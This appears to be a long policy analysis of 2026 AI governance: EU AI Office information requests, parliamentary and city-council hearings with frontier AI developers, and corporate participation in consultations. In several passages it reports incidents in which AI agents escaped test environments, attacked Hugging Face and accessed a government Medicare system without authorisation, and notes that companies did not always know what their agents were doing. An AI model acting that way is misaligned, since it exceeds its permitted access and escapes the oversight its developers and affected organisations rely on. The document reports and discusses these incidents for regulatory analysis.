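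Accounts differ on how the AI Office chose those 30. A law firm wrote on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, that they had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers who had failed to do one *or* the other, which would include a company that talked to the Commission but published nothing. The reported total also varies. Euractiv reported 30 for the copyright letters alone, but according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, used that figure for copyright and safety together. The difference could be small, because only a few companies make models advanced enough for the safety questions to apply.

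The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Virkkunen said that the safety request had not gone to every provider because the Commission was already in very close dialogue with some of them. This suggests that a company could avoid a formal request by cooperating informally, but the two developers in closest contact with Brussels apparently got one anyway. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as recipients, based on press reports, and Euronews later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. All three companies had signed the full code, so signing didn't spare them questions either. It is impossible to tell without the list whether Meta got more questions, as the guidance on signing warned.

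The sources also disagree about the date of the letters. The law firm's note gives 29 August, while Mätzler gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, which rules out the 29th for the first letters. The 29th was also a Saturday. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, based on a report by the news agency AFP, mentions that Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn that weekend about enforcing the Act. The law firm may have mistaken the date of her post for the date of the letters.

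### Could a company ignore a "simple" request?

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some parts of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. If that was also true here, replying showed more willingness to cooperate than replying to avoid a fine would have.

The confusion comes from the AI Act's separate rules for models and for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. The note on Mondaq explains that the AI Office can send either a simple request or a formal decision for the systems it supervises itself under Article 75. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. For makers of models, Article 91 instead allows the Commission to require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the note, a maker of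 models that ignores a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 101.

Euractiv also reports that companies must by law supply what the Commission formally requests. It says that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a new request, and a fine for failing to respond can follow. The Next Web reports that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. So the August letters were binding, but the reports still differ on whether the Commission could fine a company after one unanswered letter or would need to send another. "Simple" seems to describe an early and fairly gentle stage of the procedure. Regnier used the same word when explaining why the Commission wasn't naming the recipients, and added that the dialogue with all of them was continuing.

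### Who replied, and when

By 11 October, 48 days after the letters went out, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On 9 November, after 77 days, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had answered and that the Commission was analysing their answers, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports. Neither article gives a deadline or the date of any single reply, so both figures are upper limits on how long the companies took to reply, and they may have answered weeks earlier.

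Virkkunen was talking about the safety request when she said "all". The evidence on replies to the copyright letters is weaker. Arab 48 gives a number that fits those letters, but it describes the replies as being about safety and security, so it may have merged the two sets. If more than 30 companies did reply by October, many of them must have left the informal copyright questions unanswered or published no summary during the year before the Office could fine them. That would be the clearest sign in the European record that enforcement powers change behaviour, because the subject and many of the companies were the same and the main difference was that companies could now be fined for not replying. But the summer's incidents had also made AI safety a public issue, and a formal letter with precise questions is harder to overlook than an informal approach.

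Only the Commission and the companies know what the replies contain. In the year before, companies published training summaries that named no websites, so some answers may be incomplete. The companies did reply, but the AI Office has not yet said whether it got the information it wanted.

### From safety practices to particular incidents

On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents of the previous months. It asked how many there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

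Some earlier reports suggest that the AI Office had already asked about the incidents. The August round-up on Mondaq says that in its first requests the office asked which safeguards prevent models from taking unauthorised actions and what a company does when a model breaches containment. In October several outlets linked the requests to the hacks. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Brussels was increasing pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic after the hacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

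These accounts are consistent if the August letters were about general practice and the November letters were about particular events. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. That was an obvious question after the Hugging Face attack, but a company could answer it by describing its safeguards, without giving an account of any incident. In Lisbon, she said the August request was about safety measures, outside testing and monitoring, and that "specific questions" about the incidents had followed the previous Friday. She is the best source for this because she oversees the AI Office and gave both the date and the content.

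The AI Office sent formal questions about the incidents 96 days after gaining its powers and nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies were not responsible for that part of the delay. The Commission had been in contact with both of them in the meantime and may have hoped to learn enough that way. Neither company seems to have announced a response to the November questions.

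Press reports in October also described an "investigation" into the two companies, though the term was probably premature in the legal sense. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that when Virkkunen was asked in November what might come next, she said that requests for information are always the first action and that opening investigations is also possible.

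ECO also asked her whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents as the Act requires, and she said they had. But the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. This is consistent with what officials said in July, because they were speaking about that month's two disclosures and more cases came to light afterwards. Virkkunen didn't accuse the companies of hiding anything, but said they and others that had had incidents sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If she is right, the threat of a fine can have only a limited effect on reporting, because a company can't report an event it hasn't noticed. The threat could still lead companies to monitor their agents more closely, which is presumably why the August letters included questions about monitoring.

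### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The November questions also depend on an unsettled point of law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the incidents happened during tests, which the Act may not cover. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.

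Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over what a model does in a test. A Commission official responded in Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The wording supports the lawyers on one point, because the exemption depends on the stage a model has reached, and a company doesn't place a model on the market by losing control of it. The law's purpose supports the Commission's reading. Loss of control is one of the risks the Act requires makers of advanced models to address, and it would be odd if the regulator couldn't act when a model broke into a European company's systems, just because the developer hadn't started selling it. Under Article 2(8), the exemption also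 doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That may help the Commission, although a company that meant to keep its test sealed off would say it never intended to test in the real world.

An unreleased model could come under the Act in two other ways. Apollo Research argues that the law applies once a company deploys a system internally, for example by giving it to its own staff, or once people in the EU use its output. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. These arguments would matter if a developer was already using the model for its own work when the incident happened. Neither settles the question for a model that has only been tested, and Apollo Research reads the Article 2(8) exemption as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. The exemption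 also ends when a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't cover further tests of a model that customers already had. The AI Office would have to establish each model's status on the day of each incident, and its question about which models were involved would be a first step.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code's safety chapter, which has obligations that begin before release. That gives the Commission a reason to ask how they contain their tests, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the companies' reports about these incidents were voluntary, and the Commission couldn't fine them for late or missing reports. Neither company has acted as if it were exempt. Both briefed the Commission in July, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The companies can keep answering questions without conceding that the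 law requires it, so whether it does may stay unsettled until the Commission tries to fine a company over a test and the company challenges it in court.

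## What happens when legislators call AI companies to give evidence?

Legislators usually question AI companies in public, where voters and competitors can hear the replies, whereas the EU AI Office asks its questions by letter and has not published the answers. In the first half of October 2026, legislators in Australia, Britain and New York all wanted frontier developers to explain how they keep their models safe and whether the law should force them to do more. Most of the companies sent someone, but none of the witnesses named in press reports was a chief executive.

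### A complaint from 2024

Australian senators complained in 2024 that AI companies had evaded their questions. The Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March that year, and the committee published its final report in November (Australian Government, 2026). The report raised concerns that developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Google, disclosed too little, had too much market power, and had used copyrighted work and personal data without consent. It also listed as a concern "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions on these topics", as quoted by TechRepublic.

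The committee complained about how companies answered its questions, and TechRepublic mentions no refusal to attend. The committee cited the companies' avoidance as one reason for asking the government to class all general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have meant stricter testing and transparency requirements for their developers.

Evasion therefore carried some risk for the companies, but it had done them little harm by the time Australian legislators called them again. The government took until April 2026 to respond to the report. By August it was no longer considering a single regulatory framework for AI across the whole economy, according to Webb and colleagues, although it had promised narrower mandatory standards.

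### Why Altman and Amodei missed the Senate hearing

Two federal parliamentary inquiries sought evidence from AI companies in autumn 2026, and press reports do not always distinguish them clearly.

Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young chaired an inquiry by the Senate's Environment and Communications committee into how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. The inquiry was taking submissions long before the public knew about any rogue agents in Australia. The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia lodged its *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026) on 24 June.

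The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, created on 20 August, has a wider remit that includes national security, jobs and copyright. The opposition Coalition proposed it and the Labor government agreed. Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chairs it, and the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam is her deputy.

On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the June Medicare breach. Within days, the Senate inquiry wrote to Altman and Amodei asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Hanson-Young said Altman had "serious questions" to answer about the hack and that both men should discuss regulation with the Senate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

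The exact date of the requests isn't public. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic's arrived late that week, and the press had reported the requests by 26 September. So the companies had between five and seven days' notice for a hearing on the other side of the Pacific. The senators couldn't compel either man to come from abroad.

Both companies blamed the short notice. Anthropic asked for another date, and OpenAI said it couldn't arrange for its executives to appear in time, according to CNA's *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*. OpenAI also said it would stay in contact in case the committee held more hearings. It had lodged a submission with the joint committee and was already sending its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to that committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Anthropic told Bloomberg it would send executives from the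 United States and Australia, but Stan noted that the report didn't name them or specify which hearing they would attend.

A week is short notice for the head of a large company, so the explanation is plausible for Altman and Amodei, but it is less convincing for their companies. Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, David Masters, would have needed less time to prepare for a trip to Canberra. OpenAI had an executive flying to Sydney five days later. Neither company seems to have offered the senators a substitute for 1 October.

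The joint committee also had more to offer the two companies. Both are waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Other firms plan to build the centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of their computing power. Both also told the joint committee in writing that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage investment in data centres and model training there. A committee with members from both main parties was a good place to make that case. The Senate hearing was likely to be less comfortable because its chair had publicly demanded that the two men "front up".

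The late invitation and the companies' interests could both have influenced the decision. If the senators offered Altman and Amodei a later date, their response would help show how much the short notice mattered, but the reports of 28 September don't mention a new date.

### What the joint committee heard and recommended

The joint committee had not asked for Altman or Amodei, so OpenAI and Anthropic did not defy it by sending others. Kwon testified in person on 6 October. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, and its international special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, spoke by video link, and Masters also gave evidence. Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Australia for the inquiry, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026).

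Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed telling the government about the Medicare breach to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to tell people sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. He also said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment, meaning how well its models do what people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Orr said that Anthropic had looked for cases of its models accessing Australian government systems without authorisation and found none. According to Information Age, he said the company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it found any.

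Both companies acknowledged that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify a government, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it. The acknowledgement was more useful to legislators than the support, because the government was already considering such a law and a duty that also applies to competitors burdens a company less than one it takes on alone. Kwon's agreement that the breach might have stayed hidden was unhelpful to his company, but it gave members a strong argument for mandatory reporting.

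On 12 October, six days after the committee heard from OpenAI and Anthropic, Briskey and Duniam signed a letter of recommendations to the prime minister. They proposed independent safety audits by experts with access to company systems, and firm deadlines for reporting incidents. They also wanted companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by ABC News.

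The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter, and one senator's worry about interference. If the accusation is right, the letter is weaker evidence of what the members concluded from the testimony. The government said its November plan for mandatory standards was in line with the committee's advice.

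The final report was due on 30 November, but Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee had already handed it down. The report's 46 recommendations include more funding for the Australian AI Safety Institute and creating a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which would give legislators a permanent place to question companies.

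The published summaries contain little about whether the companies cooperated. The law firm Piper Alderman mentions no complaint like the one from 2024. Members may have been satisfied, but a firm that advises businesses had little reason to describe how witnesses behaved. The recommendations include embedded evaluators, which suggests that members didn't consider testimony sufficient. A committee that expected full answers from voluntary witnesses would have had less need for such evaluators.

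### Four companies in the House of Commons

The British hearing was better organised. On 22 September the House of Commons business committee invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to appear three weeks later, on 13 October, and gave them a week to confirm. According to Infobae, the invitation letters contained ten questions, on subjects including compulsory safety testing, the AI Security Institute's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a model's release.

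LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the committee asked for written answers before the hearing. The article describes an invitation, although it also says MPs had "summoned" the companies. All four accepted, so the committee didn't need to test its weak power to summon witnesses.

OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon and Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, who each run their company's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, who works on public policy, and Meta sent Rob Sherman. The committee also heard from four former employees who had become whistleblowers, and from senior British officials.

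The four companies disagreed about binding rules. Booth-Smith went furthest, telling MPs that rules for AI companies should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments weren't enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious and wanted some elements to be mandatory, beginning with incident reports. He also supported an international convention and considered voluntary commitments a poor long-term plan for the risks of the most advanced models.

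Larter didn't endorse a mandatory legal framework when MPs asked him directly, and said that Google DeepMind's priority was to work on standards. He evaded the question, since a standard can be voluntary or backed by law. Sherman welcomed Britain's existing regulators for individual sectors. His answer implies that Meta sees less need for a new law, but he didn't rule one out either.

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Wired that he wanted to expose these differences and to show that nobody could rely on the companies to regulate themselves. He drew out the disagreement by putting the same question to four competitors in one room. Once two of them had asked for binding rules, it was harder for the other two to claim that such rules were unworkable.

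MPs learned less about the models. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon said OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment hadn't progressed enough. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The cancellation is evidence of restraint, but OpenAI chose which decision to describe, and MPs had no test results to compare it with. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic considered its released models safe. He also said that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that AI could do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons.

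### A subpoena in New York

Although the New York City Council is a local legislature, it had a power over its witnesses that the Australian senators lacked. It invited the main developers to a 5 October hearing on the dangers of AI. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the session, which lasted nearly ten hours. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and now makes Grok, declined to send anyone.

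Julie Menin, the council's speaker, then issued a subpoena. Expansión was reporting on it by 28 September, a week before the hearing, although CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* could be read as placing it afterward. The most likely order is that SpaceX declined the invitation, Menin issued the subpoena, and the company still stayed away on 5 October. City officials then threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena. The council could apply to the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court.

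After the threat, SpaceX agreed to send representatives of its AI division to a session on Friday 16 October, eleven days after the hearing it had missed. Council members intended to ask about data privacy, safeguards against harm and protection for whistleblowers. CBS News published its report before the session, so it does not confirm that the representatives testified.

SpaceX doesn't seem to have explained its absence publicly, and CBS News reports no reason. It may have feared that sworn testimony would affect its lawsuits. According to Expansión, Baltimore sued X and xAI in March over sexualised images that Grok made without people's consent, and a group of teenagers brought a separate case in California. But this is only a guess, and legal risk didn't keep the other four companies away. The subpoena didn't mean the council had found SpaceX in breach of anything.

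On 5 October, representatives of the four companies that came testified under oath. Menin asked them to commit to withholding any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company hadn't chosen. The answers ABC Color reports vary, and none is a plain yes.

Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said the company wouldn't release models it didn't consider safe, had delayed releases before and would do so again if necessary. That policy leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as safe, which Menin's proposal would have changed. Dwyer also conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation weren't enough, and supported specific regulation of frontier models. Shane Cahill of Meta described a safety system with several layers but, when asked whether the company could quantify the risks, didn't want to give an imprecise answer.

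The companies disagreed about estimating the probability of threats, which could help legislators who want developers to report such estimates. Logan Graham of Anthropic said that his company publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are, although he called the work intricate. Alice Friend of Google said that no science was yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks.

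The council was considering ten bills at the time. One would require outside validation of AI systems and fine companies US$25,000 each time they deployed a system without it. The witnesses were therefore giving evidence to the people who would vote on rules for their products.

| Hearing | Invitation | Notice | Power over those invited | Who came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Senate inquiry, 1 October | About 24–26 September, to Altman and Amodei | Five to seven days | None while they were abroad | Neither chief executive; no substitute reported |
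| Australian joint committee, 6 October | Date not public; OpenAI had confirmed by 28 September | At least eight days for OpenAI | Australian corporations only, if the committee had the power | Kwon for OpenAI; Orr, Bleich and Masters for Anthropic |
| UK Commons business committee, 13 October | 22 September, to four companies | Three weeks | Summons for people in Britain; weak in practice | Policy executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; Sherman for Meta |
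| New York City Council, 5 October | Date not public; SpaceX subpoena by 28 September | At least a week for SpaceX | Subpoena, enforceable by a state court | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; SpaceX absent but due on 16 October |

SpaceX is the only company in the table known to have faced a realistic threat of court enforcement, and it soon agreed to appear. The other four testified in New York without any reported need for a subpoena, as they did in Britain, where the committee's powers are weak. Compulsion seems to have mattered mainly for SpaceX, which had already refused.

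### Would chief executives have told legislators more?

Hanson-Young wanted Altman and Amodei to testify in person, and told the Guardian that "this can't all be done behind closed doors". She had a point, because Australian ministers could already talk to Altman privately. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met him in early September, and Albanese later complained to him directly about the breach. The senators wanted to question him in public, but he did not appear before them.

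No chief executive attended any of these hearings, so a direct comparison isn't possible. We can still go through what legislators wanted to know and ask who could have told them.

The joint committee lost most by not hearing from Altman on the question of what he himself knew. Marles said that Altman hadn't mentioned the Medicare breach at their meeting. Kwon told the committee that Altman hadn't known about it then, although other people at OpenAI had. That answer was second-hand. Altman could have told the committee when he found out, and whether anyone had decided not to tell him sooner. The security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so the news took weeks to reach the top of the company. Kwon admitted that the internal process "could have been much better", but the committee had only his account of where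 it had failed.

The same meeting also suggests that a chief executive doesn't always know more than other employees. If Kwon's account is right, Marles met Altman, OpenAI's most senior person, but learned nothing about the breach because nobody had told Altman. More junior employees would have been better witnesses that week.

The British questions about personal responsibility also called for a more senior witness. MPs asked heads of policy whether executives who approve a dangerous model should answer for it. These witnesses could give the company's view on liability, but a chief executive would have had to say whether he accepted it for himself, which would be more revealing. Booth-Smith also told the committee that Anthropic would withdraw a model if there were convincing evidence of danger, but a regional head of policy presumably wouldn't make that decision.

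A specialist is usually a better witness on technical facts than a chief executive. Orr could describe what Anthropic had searched for because safeguards are his job, and Amodei would probably have needed a briefing from him to say the same. Policy executives are also well placed to explain what laws their company would accept. Such witnesses produced the clearest result of the London hearing, the split over binding rules, and four chief executives would probably have added little beyond publicity.

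Menin's request for a promise falls somewhere between these cases. Altman would have had the authority to accept on the spot, and Dwyer may not have. But none of the replies ABC Color quotes mentions a lack of authority. Dwyer's sounded like settled company policy, which Altman might well have repeated.

Weak questioning may have hurt the joint committee more than the rank of its witnesses did. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in the Guardian the day after Kwon's appearance that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions". Brookes (2026) reports in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that two weeks later Duniam demanded to know why Walsh hadn't given the committee those questions himself. Duniam's irritation is understandable, but it rather supports Walsh's criticism, because a committee shouldn't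 depend on a newspaper columnist to prepare for its most important witness.

Darcie Newland, who works on policy against gender-based violence, made a different criticism in The Point's *AI Select Committee*. She wrote that members had let AI companies advertise at a hearing and had asked nothing about existing harms, such as sexualised images made from ordinary photographs.

The committee also lacked documents. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. They show that OpenAI sent its first notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, that the agency running Medicare didn't see it until the next day, and that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The papers came from the government's own files, so no witness from the company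 was needed.

But the emails came out 48 days after Kwon testified, and the joint committee had handed down its report by the following day. If members had read the emails before 6 October, they could have asked him why the company reported a breach of a government health portal through a public tip line when its chief executive was meeting the deputy prime minister that month.

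## Do companies answer consultations more readily than inspections?

Sam Altman missed the Australian Senate's hearing in October 2026, but OpenAI had already given the joint committee a written submission. Contrasts like this suggest that developers respond faster when they can shape rules than when their conduct is being examined. The record is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. Frontier developers took part in the main consultations, but a consultation requires much less of a company than an inspection does.

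### Three consultations

Work on the EU's code of practice began in September 2024. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead it, and about 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities could comment on successive drafts. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked participants to respond through a survey by 30 March 2025. The individual replies don't appear to be public, so we can't tell which companies met the deadline.

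Meta called the second draft of the EU's AI code of practice "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that the campaigners also claimed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting. The US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter pushing back against the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

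The third draft had a simpler structure than the first two, and the campaigners believe companies succeeded in weakening the rules. But Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, also complained that the drafting "went off track early in the process", and Meta refused to sign the final code because it thought the code still overreached. Meta therefore got at most part of what it wanted, and the experts may have simplified the text for reasons other than company pressure.

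In February 2025 the White House asked for comments by 15 March on the AI Action Plan, a national strategy it was preparing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied in time, according to Just Security. Tech Monitor reported that OpenAI and Google wanted permission to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI argued that applying fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, was crucial for national security.

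The plan could hardly settle that question, because American courts were still deciding whether such training is fair use. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), the plan did include sections on building an "evaluations ecosystem" and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But the official archive kept by NITRD, a federal research programme, holds 10,068 responses, so a section that matches one company's request may also match hundreds of other people's.

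On 8 January 2026, CAISI, the American testing institute, published a request for information on how to secure AI agents. It set a deadline of 9 March and warned that it might not consider late comments (Federal Register, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all filed comments, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Google called for benchmarks designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using its authorised access.

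*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues) gives an overview of the replies. But NIST (2026) had announced from the start that the comments would inform voluntary guidelines, so there is no final rule to check for the companies' requests.

| Consultation | Developers known to have taken part | Deadline met? | Known requests | Did the final text change to match? |
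|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI | Unclear; survey replies not public | Meta: remove "regulatory overreach" | In part at most; Meta rejected the result |
| US AI Action Plan | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes, 15 March 2025 | OpenAI and Google: freedom to train on copyrighted work | Courts were still deciding the copyright question |
| CAISI request on agent security | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Individual filing dates unclear | Benchmarks for agents; new incident definitions | No final rule planned |

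### The hearing that Google and OpenAI declined

The British government consulted on AI and copyright from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Under its preferred plan, developers could have trained models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. On 4 February two House of Commons committees held a joint session on the proposals and invited Google and OpenAI.

Both companies declined. In the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said that the companies felt unable to take part in public while the consultation was live and that MPs "chose not to press them".

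Other people testified while the consultation was still open. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which speaks for about 4,000 start-ups, told MPs which option the group preferred, even though it was probably still preparing its own response. Google and OpenAI had more reason to be careful about their wording, because copyright lawsuits were under way in the United States. They could also expect questions about their own conduct. Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture committee, asked Ali, who was in no position to answer for OpenAI, whether the company had been "on the wrong side of history when it comes to IP infringement".

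On 12 March, after the consultation had closed, Onwurah wrote to both companies with four questions and a deadline of 2 April. She asked whether their responses to the government had proposed technology for an "entirely transparent" rights environment, and whether they would publish those responses. Screen Daily reported that the committee wanted to see the responses even if the companies didn't publish them. Onwurah also asked both companies to send someone to any future session.

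Google and OpenAI both replied on the last day. Google (2025) attached its full response, promised to make it public and offered to attend future sessions. OpenAI published its submission the same day. The file Google later put online is labelled February 2025, which suggests the company had finished it at least a month before MPs received it.

MPs waited 57 days from the session and 21 from the letter. The 21 days are the fairer measure of how the companies treated a request, because the committees had not challenged the first refusal.

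In *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025), OpenAI asked for a broad copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It argued that the EU's opt-out system had left developers and rights holders unsure which opt-outs were valid. Google accepted an opt-out but wanted a separate exception for commercial research. It told MPs that website owners could already refuse AI training through robots.txt, a file with instructions for automated web crawlers. It also opposed detailed disclosure of training data, citing trade secrets, security and the constantly changing web.

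Neither company got the exception it wanted. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped the opt-out plan as their preferred option and proposed to gather more evidence. They also didn't adopt a licence requirement in all cases, which 88% of responses favoured, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The outcome on transparency was closer to the high-level, industry-led commitments that technology companies had asked for. The government proposed to develop best practice with industry and experts before deciding whether to legislate.

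On 13 January 2026, more than ten months after the consultation closed, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held a session on the same subject. Google sent Roxanne Carter, who leads its policy work on AI and copyright. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, thanked her for coming because other platforms "did not feel able to do so", according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026). Keeley didn't name them. The witness list in the committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) shows that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft gave only written evidence.

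Carter's appearance also showed that a hearing can add to a written submission by letting questioners press for a direct answer. Keeley asked whether rights holders should be paid when AI systems use their work, and Carter began with a general answer about balance. After Keeley told her that she wasn't really answering the question, Carter said that Google shouldn't have to pay for training on content freely available on the web, but that deals for access to archives and similar material were right and already happening.

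### What participation figures leave out

Counting formal replies misses much of the contact between companies and governments. The UK government's *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) lists who attended seven roundtables between July and December 2025. Meta went to three, and OpenAI and Microsoft each went to two. All three companies were willing to discuss copyright in person with ministers or officials, although they gave the Lords only written evidence. Outsiders know about these meetings because the government published the lists. Meta's paper on the EU code was confidential, and there may be others like it that have not leaked.

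Trade associations make it harder to count which developers responded. The Lords heard from techUK and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which speak for technology companies. Such an association can put a developer's case to a committee without the developer appearing on the witness list. A developer can also be counted twice if both it and its association file comments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sent CAISI a collective reply, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), in addition to the companies' own filings.

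Some consultations don't reveal who took part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises more than 60 comments on its draft without naming the senders. At least a quarter of the comments came from industry, but the report doesn't show whether any came from a frontier developer.

Large totals can also mislead. The British government received 11,520 responses to its copyright consultation, many of them based on template letters that campaigners had distributed. The total shows how many people cared enough to respond, but gives little indication of how many separate arguments officials heard.

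Companies also differ in how many people they can assign to this work. In early 2025 the British, American and European deadlines all fell within five weeks. Google has specialists for such questions, while smaller firms often have to send their chief executive. James Smith, who runs a start-up less than a year old, spoke to MPs himself in February. A prompt reply from a large developer may therefore reflect the size of its policy team more than its willingness to cooperate.

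### Expertise and influence

Governments have good reasons to want companies' comments. Developers see how their models behave long before most regulators do, and they know which tests and records are practical. The comments on incident definitions are an example. If the official definition assumes an intruder, an agency may not record harm done by an AI agent that had permission to use the system. People who work with agents every day are likely to notice this gap first.

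The EU particularly needed this kind of help. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the provisions fairly vague, so the drafters of the code had to work out much of the detail. But vague law also gives more power to whoever fills in the detail. The paper concludes that industry significantly shaped the code, and that the code leaves companies considerable discretion over how they comply.

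Companies' comments often cite less evidence than the argument from expertise would suggest. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, found that industry commenters cited significantly less evidence of every type than other groups, apart from individuals whose comments contained little information. They relied mostly on websites, and business commenters referred to their own research most often. A comment can still be useful without citations, like the one on incident definitions, but officials who want published evidence will often find more of it in comments from outside the industry.

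The same findings weaken the idea that the industry as a whole is capturing regulators (getting them to serve its interests) by submitting large amounts of evidence. *Honest Brokers* attributes that risk to a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own research. It also cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has argued that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group hasn't captured the regulator.

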